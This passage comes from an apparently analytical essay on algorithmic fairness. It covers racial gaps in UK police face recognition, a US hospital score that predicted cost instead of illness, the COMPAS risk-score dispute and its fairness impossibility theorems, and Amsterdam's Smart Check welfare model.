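| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

The gap appears because the software tends to give two different Black women a higher similarity score than two different white women. A threshold of 0.90 is above all these scores. As the police lower the threshold, it starts to produce false matches for Black women well before it does for white women. Race alone doesn't describe the problem, since the rate for Black men at 0.80 was only 0.4%.

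A lower threshold can widen or narrow the gap, depending on how one measures it. At 0.80, searches for Black women produced a wrong match almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. At 0.70, the ratio was only about five to one, but the difference had grown from 10 percentage points to 57. An official who reported only the ratio could claim that the lower threshold was fairer.

The strictest setting, 0.90, produced no wrong matches, but the gap between racial groups then appeared in missed matches instead. The software found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. A missed match does little harm to a suspect, but it can matter a great deal to the victim of a crime, or to the family of a missing person whom the police are trying to identify.

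The police had known about the bias for over a year when the results came out. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on internal documents, that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold for matches. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

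If the laboratory's photographs are any guide, that fall is much too large to consist only of correct matches, because even the 0.90 threshold lost only about 8% of the correct matches there. Either many of the lost leads were the wrong people, or blurred camera stills score much lower than clear portraits. Probably both are true, and the second would give the police a fair reason to object.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold they had gone back to. But according to the official summary, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting the police use. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least a tenth of the searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody else.

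Ministers had known of the bias since October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, heard of it only the week before issuing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), and called this disappointing.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors for any group across a range of thresholds. A gap reappeared below that range. At a setting where 5% of searches returned a wrong match overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although differences this size between ethnic groups could have been chance. The error-free results also came from the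 same clear photographs of cooperative volunteers. The police database is about a hundred times as large as the one in the test, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike.

A rule requiring representative training data would probably help with face recognition, but a better rule would require enough pictures of every group, however small. A training set that mirrored the population of England and Wales, where 4.0% of people are Black, would contain only about 2% Black women, a smaller share than dark-skinned women had in the test set that Buolamwini and Gebru criticised. Even the better rule would not have helped the people in the police database. Cognitec had already released better versions of its software that the police had not installed, so those people needed a rule about updates and thresholds.

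### More accurate software and more surveillance

Who is wrongly matched also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated who would appear as the top wrong match at a threshold of 0.70. If the police searched for all groups equally often, 37% of these people would be Black women and 4% white men. If searches followed arrest figures, in which about 1% of those arrested are Black women and 69% are white men, the shares would be 9% and 29%. Black women's share of wrong matches would still be far larger than their share of searches. But the results changed so much that the laboratory concluded the mix of searches can matter more than the bias in the algorithm.

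In South Wales, officers can photograph someone with a smartphone and check the face on the spot. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports 2025 figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. People from ethnic minorities were 24% of the 271 people scanned, 11% of those arrested and about 7% of the population. The force uses a program called NeoFace. According to ID Tech Wire, an earlier test by the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant racial gap in NeoFace at the setting that London's police use for live cameras. So people from minorities can face more checks even where the software treats groups about equally. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO asks forces to test for bias from the technology's design and the choice of people on a watchlist, as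 well as from training data.

A wrong match harms someone only when people act on it. The police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). As of November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, though nobody knows how many innocent people they questioned. The United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking. Better software might have prevented the bad match, but police could also have avoided the arrest by checking the surveillance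 footage, which showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

Some critics don't want the software improved. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, gives the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that face recognition is too dangerous in police hands "whether it is fully accurate or not". A more accurate program is more useful for tracking people, and it removes the criticism that has most embarrassed its users. Removing the bias could therefore lead the police to watch everyone more closely, and minorities most closely if officers keep choosing whom to scan as they did in South Wales.

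Police use of face recognition is growing. British forces ran just over half a million searches of the national database between 2018 and 2024, and at the current rate of 25,000 a month they would run as many in 20 months. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were also using live cameras that scan passers-by, according to Parliament's research office, POST. This growth isn't evidence that accuracy increases use, since the forces were expanding their searches with software they knew to be biased. The objection is a reason to set separate limits on when the police may search. Choosing inaccurate software instead would only add wrongful arrests to the surveillance. In November 2026 the British government promised new laws and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

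### A hospital score that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complicated illnesses and use commercial software to choose the patients. The software gives each person a risk score, and a high score can get them into the programme. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. For example, the Black patients' illnesses were more often out of control. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that they would have made up 46.5% without the disparity.

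The software predicted cost instead of illness. Cost was a natural choice because sick people generally cost more and an insurer has a bill for every treatment. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the software rated them as healthier than they were.

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients but only $1,500 on Black patients, who find it harder to see a doctor. The software predicts these costs perfectly, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,500.

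| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost, white patient | Predicted cost, Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 (admitted) | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 (admitted) | $7,500 (admitted) |

A Black patient needs five conditions to qualify, one more than a white patient. Among patients with a score of $6,000, Black patients have four conditions and white patients have three. The software can produce this result without data on race, because patients' past bills already reflect the lower spending on Black patients.

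Suppose a regulator makes the health system improve its data. Correcting every mistake in the bills would barely change the scores, because billing mistakes did not cause the problem. If the developer added records until there were as many Black patients as white ones, the software would get even better at predicting that a Black patient with four conditions will cost $6,000. Including people who hardly ever see a doctor could make things worse, since their records would show almost no costs. An auditor who compared the predicted costs with the real ones would find no errors for either group.

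Extra data improved face recognition because the labels record whether two photographs show the same person, which doesn't depend on how well a hospital, an employer or the police have treated that person. Each correctly labelled pair therefore trains the program to do what its users want. The hospital software, however, learns from bills to predict spending, so if spending is unequal, more bills only make it reproduce that inequality more accurately, even when every bill is correct.

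Changing the label goes to the source of the problem. If the software in the example predicted the number of chronic conditions, everyone with four would get in, whatever their race. The developer might not need a single new patient record, since the diagnoses may already be in the files. But a diagnosis also requires a visit to a doctor. If doctors have found only three of a Black patient's four conditions, the new score will still leave that patient out. Blood tests and blood pressure readings are closer to the illness itself, though they too exist only for people whom somebody has tested. So a new label can reduce the bias by a lot or a little, depending on how far it shares the faults of the old one. (Courts that use re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending face a similar difficulty.)

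The hospital's records could therefore satisfy a rule that requires representative and error-free data, as the EU AI Act partly does, while sick Black patients were still turned away because of the score. A bill for $6,000 is an accurate record of $6,000, so a regulator would have to stretch the word "error" to cover the mistake of using it as a label for health. A rule that covers only the records will not catch that mistake.

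To catch this kind of bias, a rule would have to make developers state what the decision should be based on, then show that their label tracks it equally well for each group. A hospital could do this because medical tests measure illness separately from the bills. A bank would find it much harder, because it would need to know whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

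## The COMPAS dispute and why fairness measures conflict

People who agree on what a model should predict can still disagree about whether it treats two groups equally. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, its maker, studied the same data and denied this. They disagreed mainly about how to measure fairness. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect score can't satisfy both sides' measures when one group is re-arrested at a higher rate than the other.

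### One score and two verdicts

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It uses a questionnaire that covers topics such as prior arrests, employment, housing and friends' criminal behaviour, but not race. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* examined scores given in 2013 and 2014 to over 7,000 people under arrest in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

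ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and treated any score above 4, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a flag. The table covers the 6,150 Black and white defendants among the 7,214 in this part of the analysis.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
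| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| False discovery rate | 37.0% | 40.9% |

ProPublica found that among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of those who were Black and 23% of those who were white. The opposite mistake favoured white defendants, since nearly half of the white defendants who were arrested again had received a low score.

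Northpointe found that 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants COMPAS had flagged were arrested again, so a flag meant about the same for both groups. In its *Response to ProPublica*, issued under the equivant brand that now covers its products, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Individual scores also meant about the same for both groups. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

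ProPublica's measure gives the chance that someone who won't reoffend is flagged anyway, so it matters to a defendant who has no intention of reoffending. A judge looking at a flagged defendant will care about the chance that the flag is right, which is Northpointe's measure. The two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the share of wrong predictions among everyone predicted to have the trait, but that is the false discovery rate. A law with that wording would apply ProPublica's term to Northpointe's measure.

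Northpointe objected that ProPublica had ignored the higher base rate among Black defendants. ProPublica replied that it had adjusted for this by comparing defendants of the same age, sex, criminal history and record of later arrests. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. Something besides these factors therefore seems to raise their scores, though not necessarily race itself. The comparison left out much of the questionnaire, and answers about work or housing could act as proxies for race.

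ProPublica also replied, less convincingly, that flagged white defendants are more likely to reoffend than flagged Black defendants. It based this on a calculation that a flag raises the odds of a new arrest more for white defendants. But by its own figures, 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. The white rate is lower despite the larger increase in odds because white defendants start from a lower base rate.

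ProPublica's data also have faults. ProPublica checked 400 random cases and found that it had matched 3.75% of them to the wrong records. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year samples, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calculated how the gap in errors would affect defendants if each flag added 100 days in jail. Black defendants would spend an average of 21 more days in jail than white defendants among people with no new arrest, and 20 more among people with one. Criminal history explains only part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of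 the charge.

### The identity that links the measures

Both sides' measures come from the same four counts, so they can't vary independently. Chouldechova links them in an equation with three inputs. The first is the base rate, *p*. The second is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right, which equals 100% minus the false discovery rate. The third is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of true cases that the tool flags, which equals 100% minus the false negative rate.

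Take a group of N people, of whom *p* × N will have a new arrest. The tool correctly flags TPR × *p* × N of them. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying by this fraction gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*) × N people who will have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

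Suppose a tool works equally well, by Northpointe's standard, for two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60% of its flags are right and it catches 60% of the true cases. But the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will have a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| All flags (60% of them right) | 500 | 300 |
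| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Will have no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17.1% |

A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group B. This gap arises because group A has more true cases, not because anyone tampered with the scores. When the tool's flags are right equally often in both groups, it makes more wrong flags in group A, and those fall on fewer harmless people.

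A developer could close the gap in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to flag fewer people in group A. If 60% of the flags must still be right, the tool could then catch only 26% of that group's true cases, down from 60%. Another is to flag more harmless people in group B until its false positive rate also reaches 40%. Wrong flags would rise from 120 to 280, and only 39% of the flags in group B would be right. A judge would then have good reason to take a flag less seriously for group B, which defeats the purpose of using one score for everybody.

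The tradeoff is similar in the real data. Chouldechova calculated that lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to match white defendants', while keeping flags equally reliable for both groups, would raise the share of Black reoffenders who were not flagged from 28% to about 70%.

The identity also shows how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so with equal PPV and TPR, the false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.91, because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended but only 52% of the white defendants who did. Its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which offset part of this difference. The difference in base rates therefore made some gap unavoidable, but not a gap of exactly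 this size.

### What the theorems rule out

Chouldechova's theorem follows from the identity. It applies to any tool that sorts people into flagged and not flagged. If two groups have different base rates and the tool's flags are equally reliable for both, then its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The theorem has two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, all the measures can match. They can also match if the tool predicts perfectly. (Strictly, it is enough that every flag is right, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups. Such a tool could still miss some cases.)

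Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a flag. They set three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who get a score of 20%, 20% should turn out to be true cases, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who are true cases should have the same average score in each group.
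- *Balance for the negative class*: people who are not true cases should also have the same average score in each group.

The measures conflict because of what they require of average scores. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate. Suppose that in both groups, true cases average 70% and everyone else averages 30%, which satisfies both balance conditions. In group A, half the people are true cases, so the average score is 50%, which matches the base rate. In group B, only 30% are true cases, but the average score is 42%, which overstates the group's risk by 12 points. When base rates differ, scores can meet all three conditions only if true cases average 100% and everyone else averages 0%, which is perfect prediction.

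Kleinberg and colleagues found that all three fairness conditions can hold together only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Equal base rates make this possible but don't guarantee it. The researchers prove it is possible by giving everyone the same score, which satisfies all three conditions but doesn't help a judge tell defendants apart.

The theorems hold however anyone computes the score. A judge who estimated risks without a computer would face the same conflict, so abandoning COMPAS would not have removed it. A regulator can't require equality on all these measures and expect developers to achieve it by trying harder. But the theorems concern exact equality on every measure at once, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

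### How close a tool can get

A more accurate tool can make fewer errors in both groups and narrow the gap between their false positive rates. If the tool in the example had a PPV and TPR of 90% instead of 60%, it would wrongly flag 50 people in group A and 30 in group B. The false positive rates would fall to 10% and 4.3%, and the gap would shrink from 23 points to 6. COMPAS had plenty of room to improve, since it misclassified about a third of the defendants in ProPublica's sample.

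Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners seldom need exact equality between groups, and that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. In theory and in experiments with five real datasets, they found many models that came close to equality on the false positive rate, the false negative rate and PPV, even where base rates differed moderately. Such models could be easier to find when the number of loans or interviews is limited.

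Suppose a developer accepts gaps of up to 10 percentage points between groups. For group A, the tool has a PPV of 65% and a TPR of 55%. For group B, the PPV is 55% and the TPR is 65%. The false positive rates are then about 30% and 23%, so all three gaps are within the limit. The identity permits this combination, but the available facts about defendants may not be good enough to build a tool that achieves it. Bell and colleagues' experiments are therefore more persuasive than their algebra alone.

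Their result is compatible with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, who had shown that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Many real cases are close enough if the tolerance is a few points. Other work points the same way. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjusted models' outputs after training and improved three conflicting measures together with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real datasets in which the theorems often overstated the practical trade-off. (Some lenders have likewise found models that narrow gaps at little cost.)

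A regulator could therefore reasonably ask a company to show that it had looked for such a model. The tolerance still matters, because a 10-point gap in false positive rates means 100 extra wrong flags for every 1,000 harmless people in the worse-off group, and few people in that group would consider the rates approximately equal.

### What better data can and cannot change

Balanced training data cannot remove the conflict. The two groups in the worked example already have 1,000 people each. Adding more people to either group would not change its base rate, as long as the new people were typical of the group. Better data might shrink the gap by making the tool more accurate, as more varied photographs probably did in face recognition, but the measures would still conflict.

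A developer could instead balance the outcomes, for example by removing real cases of people who were arrested again from group A's training data until both groups had a base rate of 30%. The model would then learn that about 30% of group A will have a new arrest. But half of the real defendants from group A will still have one, so the scores would understate their risk by 20 points on average. This gives up calibration for another goal. That may be sensible, but a rule that merely asks for "balanced" data would hide the choice.

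This all assumes that the difference in base rates is real. ProPublica's data record arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that put police clearance rates at 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) notes that police often arrest, and courts often convict, Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor offences such as drug use. If so, re-arrest is a faulty label for reoffending, as medical cost was for the hospital software.

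Suppose half of the people in both groups actually reoffend. The police catch every reoffender in group A but only 300 of the 500 in group B. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 30%, as in the example, although the true rates are equal. Suppose also that 60 of group B's 120 "wrong" flags fell on reoffenders the police missed.

| | Group A | Group B, by arrests | Group B, by actual offences |
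|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% | 240 / 300 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17.1% | 60 / 500 = 12% |

The flags were equally reliable for both groups when judged by arrests, but they are much less reliable for group A when judged by offences, and the gap in false positive rates is wider than it seemed. In this case, Northpointe's defence would fail on its own measure, and nobody could detect that from the arrest records.

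*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) calculates how biased arrest data would have to be to overturn a finding about fairness. In data from a sentencing commission, a small difference in the chance of arrest could account for all the miscalibration. In the COMPAS data, racial disparities could be worse when measured by offences than by arrests, even if both groups offend at the same rate.

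With accurate labels, the conflict in this example could disappear, because the true base rates are equal. But a developer can't look up the crimes that the police missed. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent offences, which researchers think are less prone to this bias. That helps only in part, and violent crime is harder to predict. In ProPublica's analysis, only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime went on to do so.

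If past injustice has made the base rates differ, the fairness measures conflict even when the labels are accurate. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that choosing between formal measures leads to narrow reforms that leave unjust conditions and institutions unchanged. For bail, a broader reform could be to fund services that help released defendants stay out of trouble. This could reduce the difference in base rates, which no adjustment to the training data can do, but judges would still have to decide about defendants in the meantime.

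### Whether every measure is a requirement of fairness

The theorems are less troubling if fairness does not require all of the conflicting measures. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that calibration is the only one it could require. Hedden describes a predictor that seems perfectly fair but fails the other measures.

In Hedden's example, each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then enters one of two rooms at random. The predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Room A has 12 people with a 75% chance and 8 with a 12.5% chance. Room B has 10 people with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads at exactly the labeled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

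The base rates are equal and the predictor treats everybody alike, but the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B, and PPV is 75% in A and 60% in B. The predictor fails ten of the eleven measures that Hedden lists, all but calibration. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50%, and nobody has treated the people there unfairly.

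The example shows that a gap in error rates is not always unfair. It shows less about COMPAS, as Hedden partly concedes. Nobody oppressed the people in room B, and being in that room did not affect their coins, whereas race has shaped where people live, what work they find and how often the police stop them. *People are not coins* (2022) replies that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Hedden also accepts that failing a fairness measure can be evidence of unfairness, which is often all a regulator needs to begin an investigation.

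Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives further arguments against requiring equal false positive rates. One is that the rate depends on who is in the data. If the police arrested 500 more harmless people from group A, and the tool flagged none of them, group A's false positive rate would drop from 40% to 20%. Nobody already in the group would be better off, and 500 people would have been arrested for nothing.

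Hu's 2025 objection to calibration, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, is that an imperfect score can't be calibrated for every group people belong to, so it never means the same thing for everyone. COMPAS scores, for example, were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

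A calibrated score can even be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants reoffend, and the official detains anyone whose risk score exceeds 30%. He uses all the available facts to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores those facts for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated, yet he detains the riskiest Black defendants and no white ones. A bank can similarly discriminate against creditworthy people in poor areas by judging applicants only by their district.

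The philosophers Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a compromise called *spanning*. This condition is weaker than calibration but keeps some of its appeal, and it is compatible with equal error rates.

### The case for one cut-off

Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend a different idea of equality, in which people with the same risk get the same treatment. They argue that if a court thinks it worth detaining five people to prevent one violent crime, it should detain anyone whose risk is above 20% and release everyone else, whatever their race. Any other rule that detained the same number of people would release some who are riskier than some of those it detains.

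Closing the gap in false positive rates generally requires a separate cut-off for each race. A court might detain white defendants with a risk of 10% or more, but Black defendants only if their risk is 20% or more. A white defendant with a risk of 15% would then stay in jail, while a Black defendant with the same risk would be released.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the downsides of such rules in Broward County. They built their own model from the records of 3,377 defendants and set each rule to detain 30% of them. A single cut-off for everyone would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The table compares this rule with rules that equalise a fairness measure between the two groups.

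| What the rule equalises | Violent crime by released defendants | Share of those detained whom one cut-off would have released |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 9% more | 17% |
| False positive rates | 7% more | 14% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% more | 10% |

These harms are large enough to take seriously, and the extra crimes would have real victims. But the figures are estimates for one county, based on recorded arrests. The calculation also assumes that a night in jail harms everyone equally. A defendant with no savings, for example, may lose a job or a home after a few weeks in jail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Long argues that if mistakes harm one group more, fairness requires a different cut-off for that group. The case for one cut-off is therefore strongest where the scores are accurate and mistakes do about the same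 harm in each group, and a court should check both conditions before relying on a single cut-off.

### How the law might choose

American law uses neither side's measure as its test. Under constitutional law, Corbett-Davies and Goel explain, courts closely scrutinize government decisions based explicitly on race. This makes separate cut-offs by race hard to defend, even when they are meant to help a disadvantaged group. Disparate-impact law, which applies in fields such as employment and housing, comes closer to comparing selection rates. COMPAS flagged 59% of the Black defendants and 35% of the white ones, a gap that neither side treated as the main issue. Such a gap would open a disparate-impact case but not settle it.

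The rule against using protected characteristics can make risk scores less accurate. Women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex can overstate their risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin has used separate tools for men and women for this reason.

*Legally grounded fairness objectives* (2020) suggests assigning a penalty to each departure from each fairness measure and choosing the cut-offs with the lowest total penalty. With the COMPAS data, this gave cut-offs of 0.54 and 0.41, which slightly favoured Black defendants. The method makes the compromise explicit, but somebody still has to set the penalties, and an American court would probably object to the separate cut-offs.

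A more recent proposal may suit the law better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King argued in 2025 that fairness means caring equally about each group, and that the ratio of false positives to false negatives within each group is a sign of this. COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants but only 0.8 among white defendants, so it leaned towards harshness for Black defendants and leniency for white defendants. Different base rates alone need not produce such an imbalance, since in the worked example the two kinds of mistake are equally common within each group.

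Babic and Johnson King treat an imbalance only as initial evidence of unfairness, which fits the way discrimination cases already work. A claimant could point to the imbalance, and the organisation would then have to explain it. The explanation may be innocent, because applying one cut-off to groups with different spreads of risk can also produce an imbalance.

The right measure also depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. If COMPAS flags lead to jail, a high false positive rate among Black defendants is grounds for serious complaint. If they lead to free job training, the same rate means that more Black people get help they did not strictly need, and the group with more missed cases has the stronger complaint. A law that named one measure for every system would therefore be wrong for some of them. It could instead require each organisation to say in advance which mistake does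 the most harm to the people it judges, and to compare groups on that mistake. Amsterdam faced this choice when it built a model to select welfare applications for investigation.

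## Amsterdam's welfare check and its reweighted training data

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The Netherlands was then discovering how badly such models could go wrong. Over six years, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefits fraud. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. The benefits office had used a risk model to choose whom to check. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, notes that the model could select people by nationality, and that poor, single and non-Dutch parents were over-represented among those it rated as risky. Rotterdam used another model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated those with the highest scores. According to Lighthouse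 Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the Rotterdam model, the 315 inputs included age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The model was more than twice as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as those with good Dutch. Rotterdam suspended it after failing to remove the bias.

### How Smart Check chose applications

In Amsterdam's existing process, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped its model, Smart Check, would lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use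 AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess.

Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each fact about the applicant, reads a number off each curve and adds the numbers up to get a score. (Some versions also include a few combinations of two facts.) A caseworker can therefore see how much of a score comes from, say, the applicant's savings. Smart Check used 15 facts, or *features*, including previous benefits, income, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and also postcodes, because they can act as proxies. The model flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56 for investigation.

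An explainable model can still learn from poor data. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, and the label was whether the case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that its staff interpreted this subjectively. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases were positive, whereas caseworkers in practice flagged only around 7% of people. (Rotterdam's data had the same fault. About half of its training cases were positive, against 21% in a random sample of recipients.)

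The data on past investigations also leaves out everyone the city never investigated. A model trained on it learns to tell justified suspicions from unjustified ones, which is a different task from picking out suspicious applications among ordinary ones. The imaginary bank had a similar problem because it had no repayment records for people it had refused.

### A model unfair to both groups

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the Smart Check model and found a heavy bias against migrants and men. That month, the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) told staff that biases often arise because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check used neither sex nor nationality, so some of its permitted features must have been proxies for them.

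Outsiders can rarely check such findings. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that little evidence exists on how public-sector AI behaves once it is in use. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned the totals. This method depends on trusting the city, which failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. The table shows the results for the original model, with the last two rows derived from the others.

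| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Base rate (share worth investigating) | about 60% | about 47% |
| False negative rate | about 41% | about 56% |

The model's flag and error rates imply the base rates, meaning the shares of applicants who were worth investigating. For every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, 177 of them wrongly. Those 177 were 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, so about 403 did not warrant it and about 597 did. The same calculation for 1,000 Dutch applicants gives 346 flags, 137 of them wrong, and 470 people worth investigating. Base rates this high suggest that the figures describe a set of cases with many suspicious applications, rather than applicants in general.

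As with COMPAS, both groups had grounds to complain. Among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, the model was far more likely to flag those who were not Dutch, while its flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken.

The city wanted to equalise the *false positive share* rather than either of these measures. This is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group, including those who deserved investigation. The city reasoned that needless investigations do real harm, so each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

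The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, and Lighthouse sometimes mixes up the two names. The shares were 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% for Dutch ones, so Lighthouse describes non-Dutch people as 30% more likely to be wrongly selected. The false positive rate counts only people with nothing wrong in their applications, and among them the model was 70% more likely to flag those who were not Dutch.

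Equalizing the share of each group that is wrongly flagged can therefore leave unequal false positive rates. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch share, the false positive rates would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants. A blameless non-Dutch applicant would have been about a third more likely to be flagged than a blameless Dutch one, even though the model would have passed the city's test perfectly. This problem matters a lot in data where half the cases are positive, but it almost disappears when few people in either group deserve investigation, because nearly everyone is then blameless.

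### How the city reweighted its data

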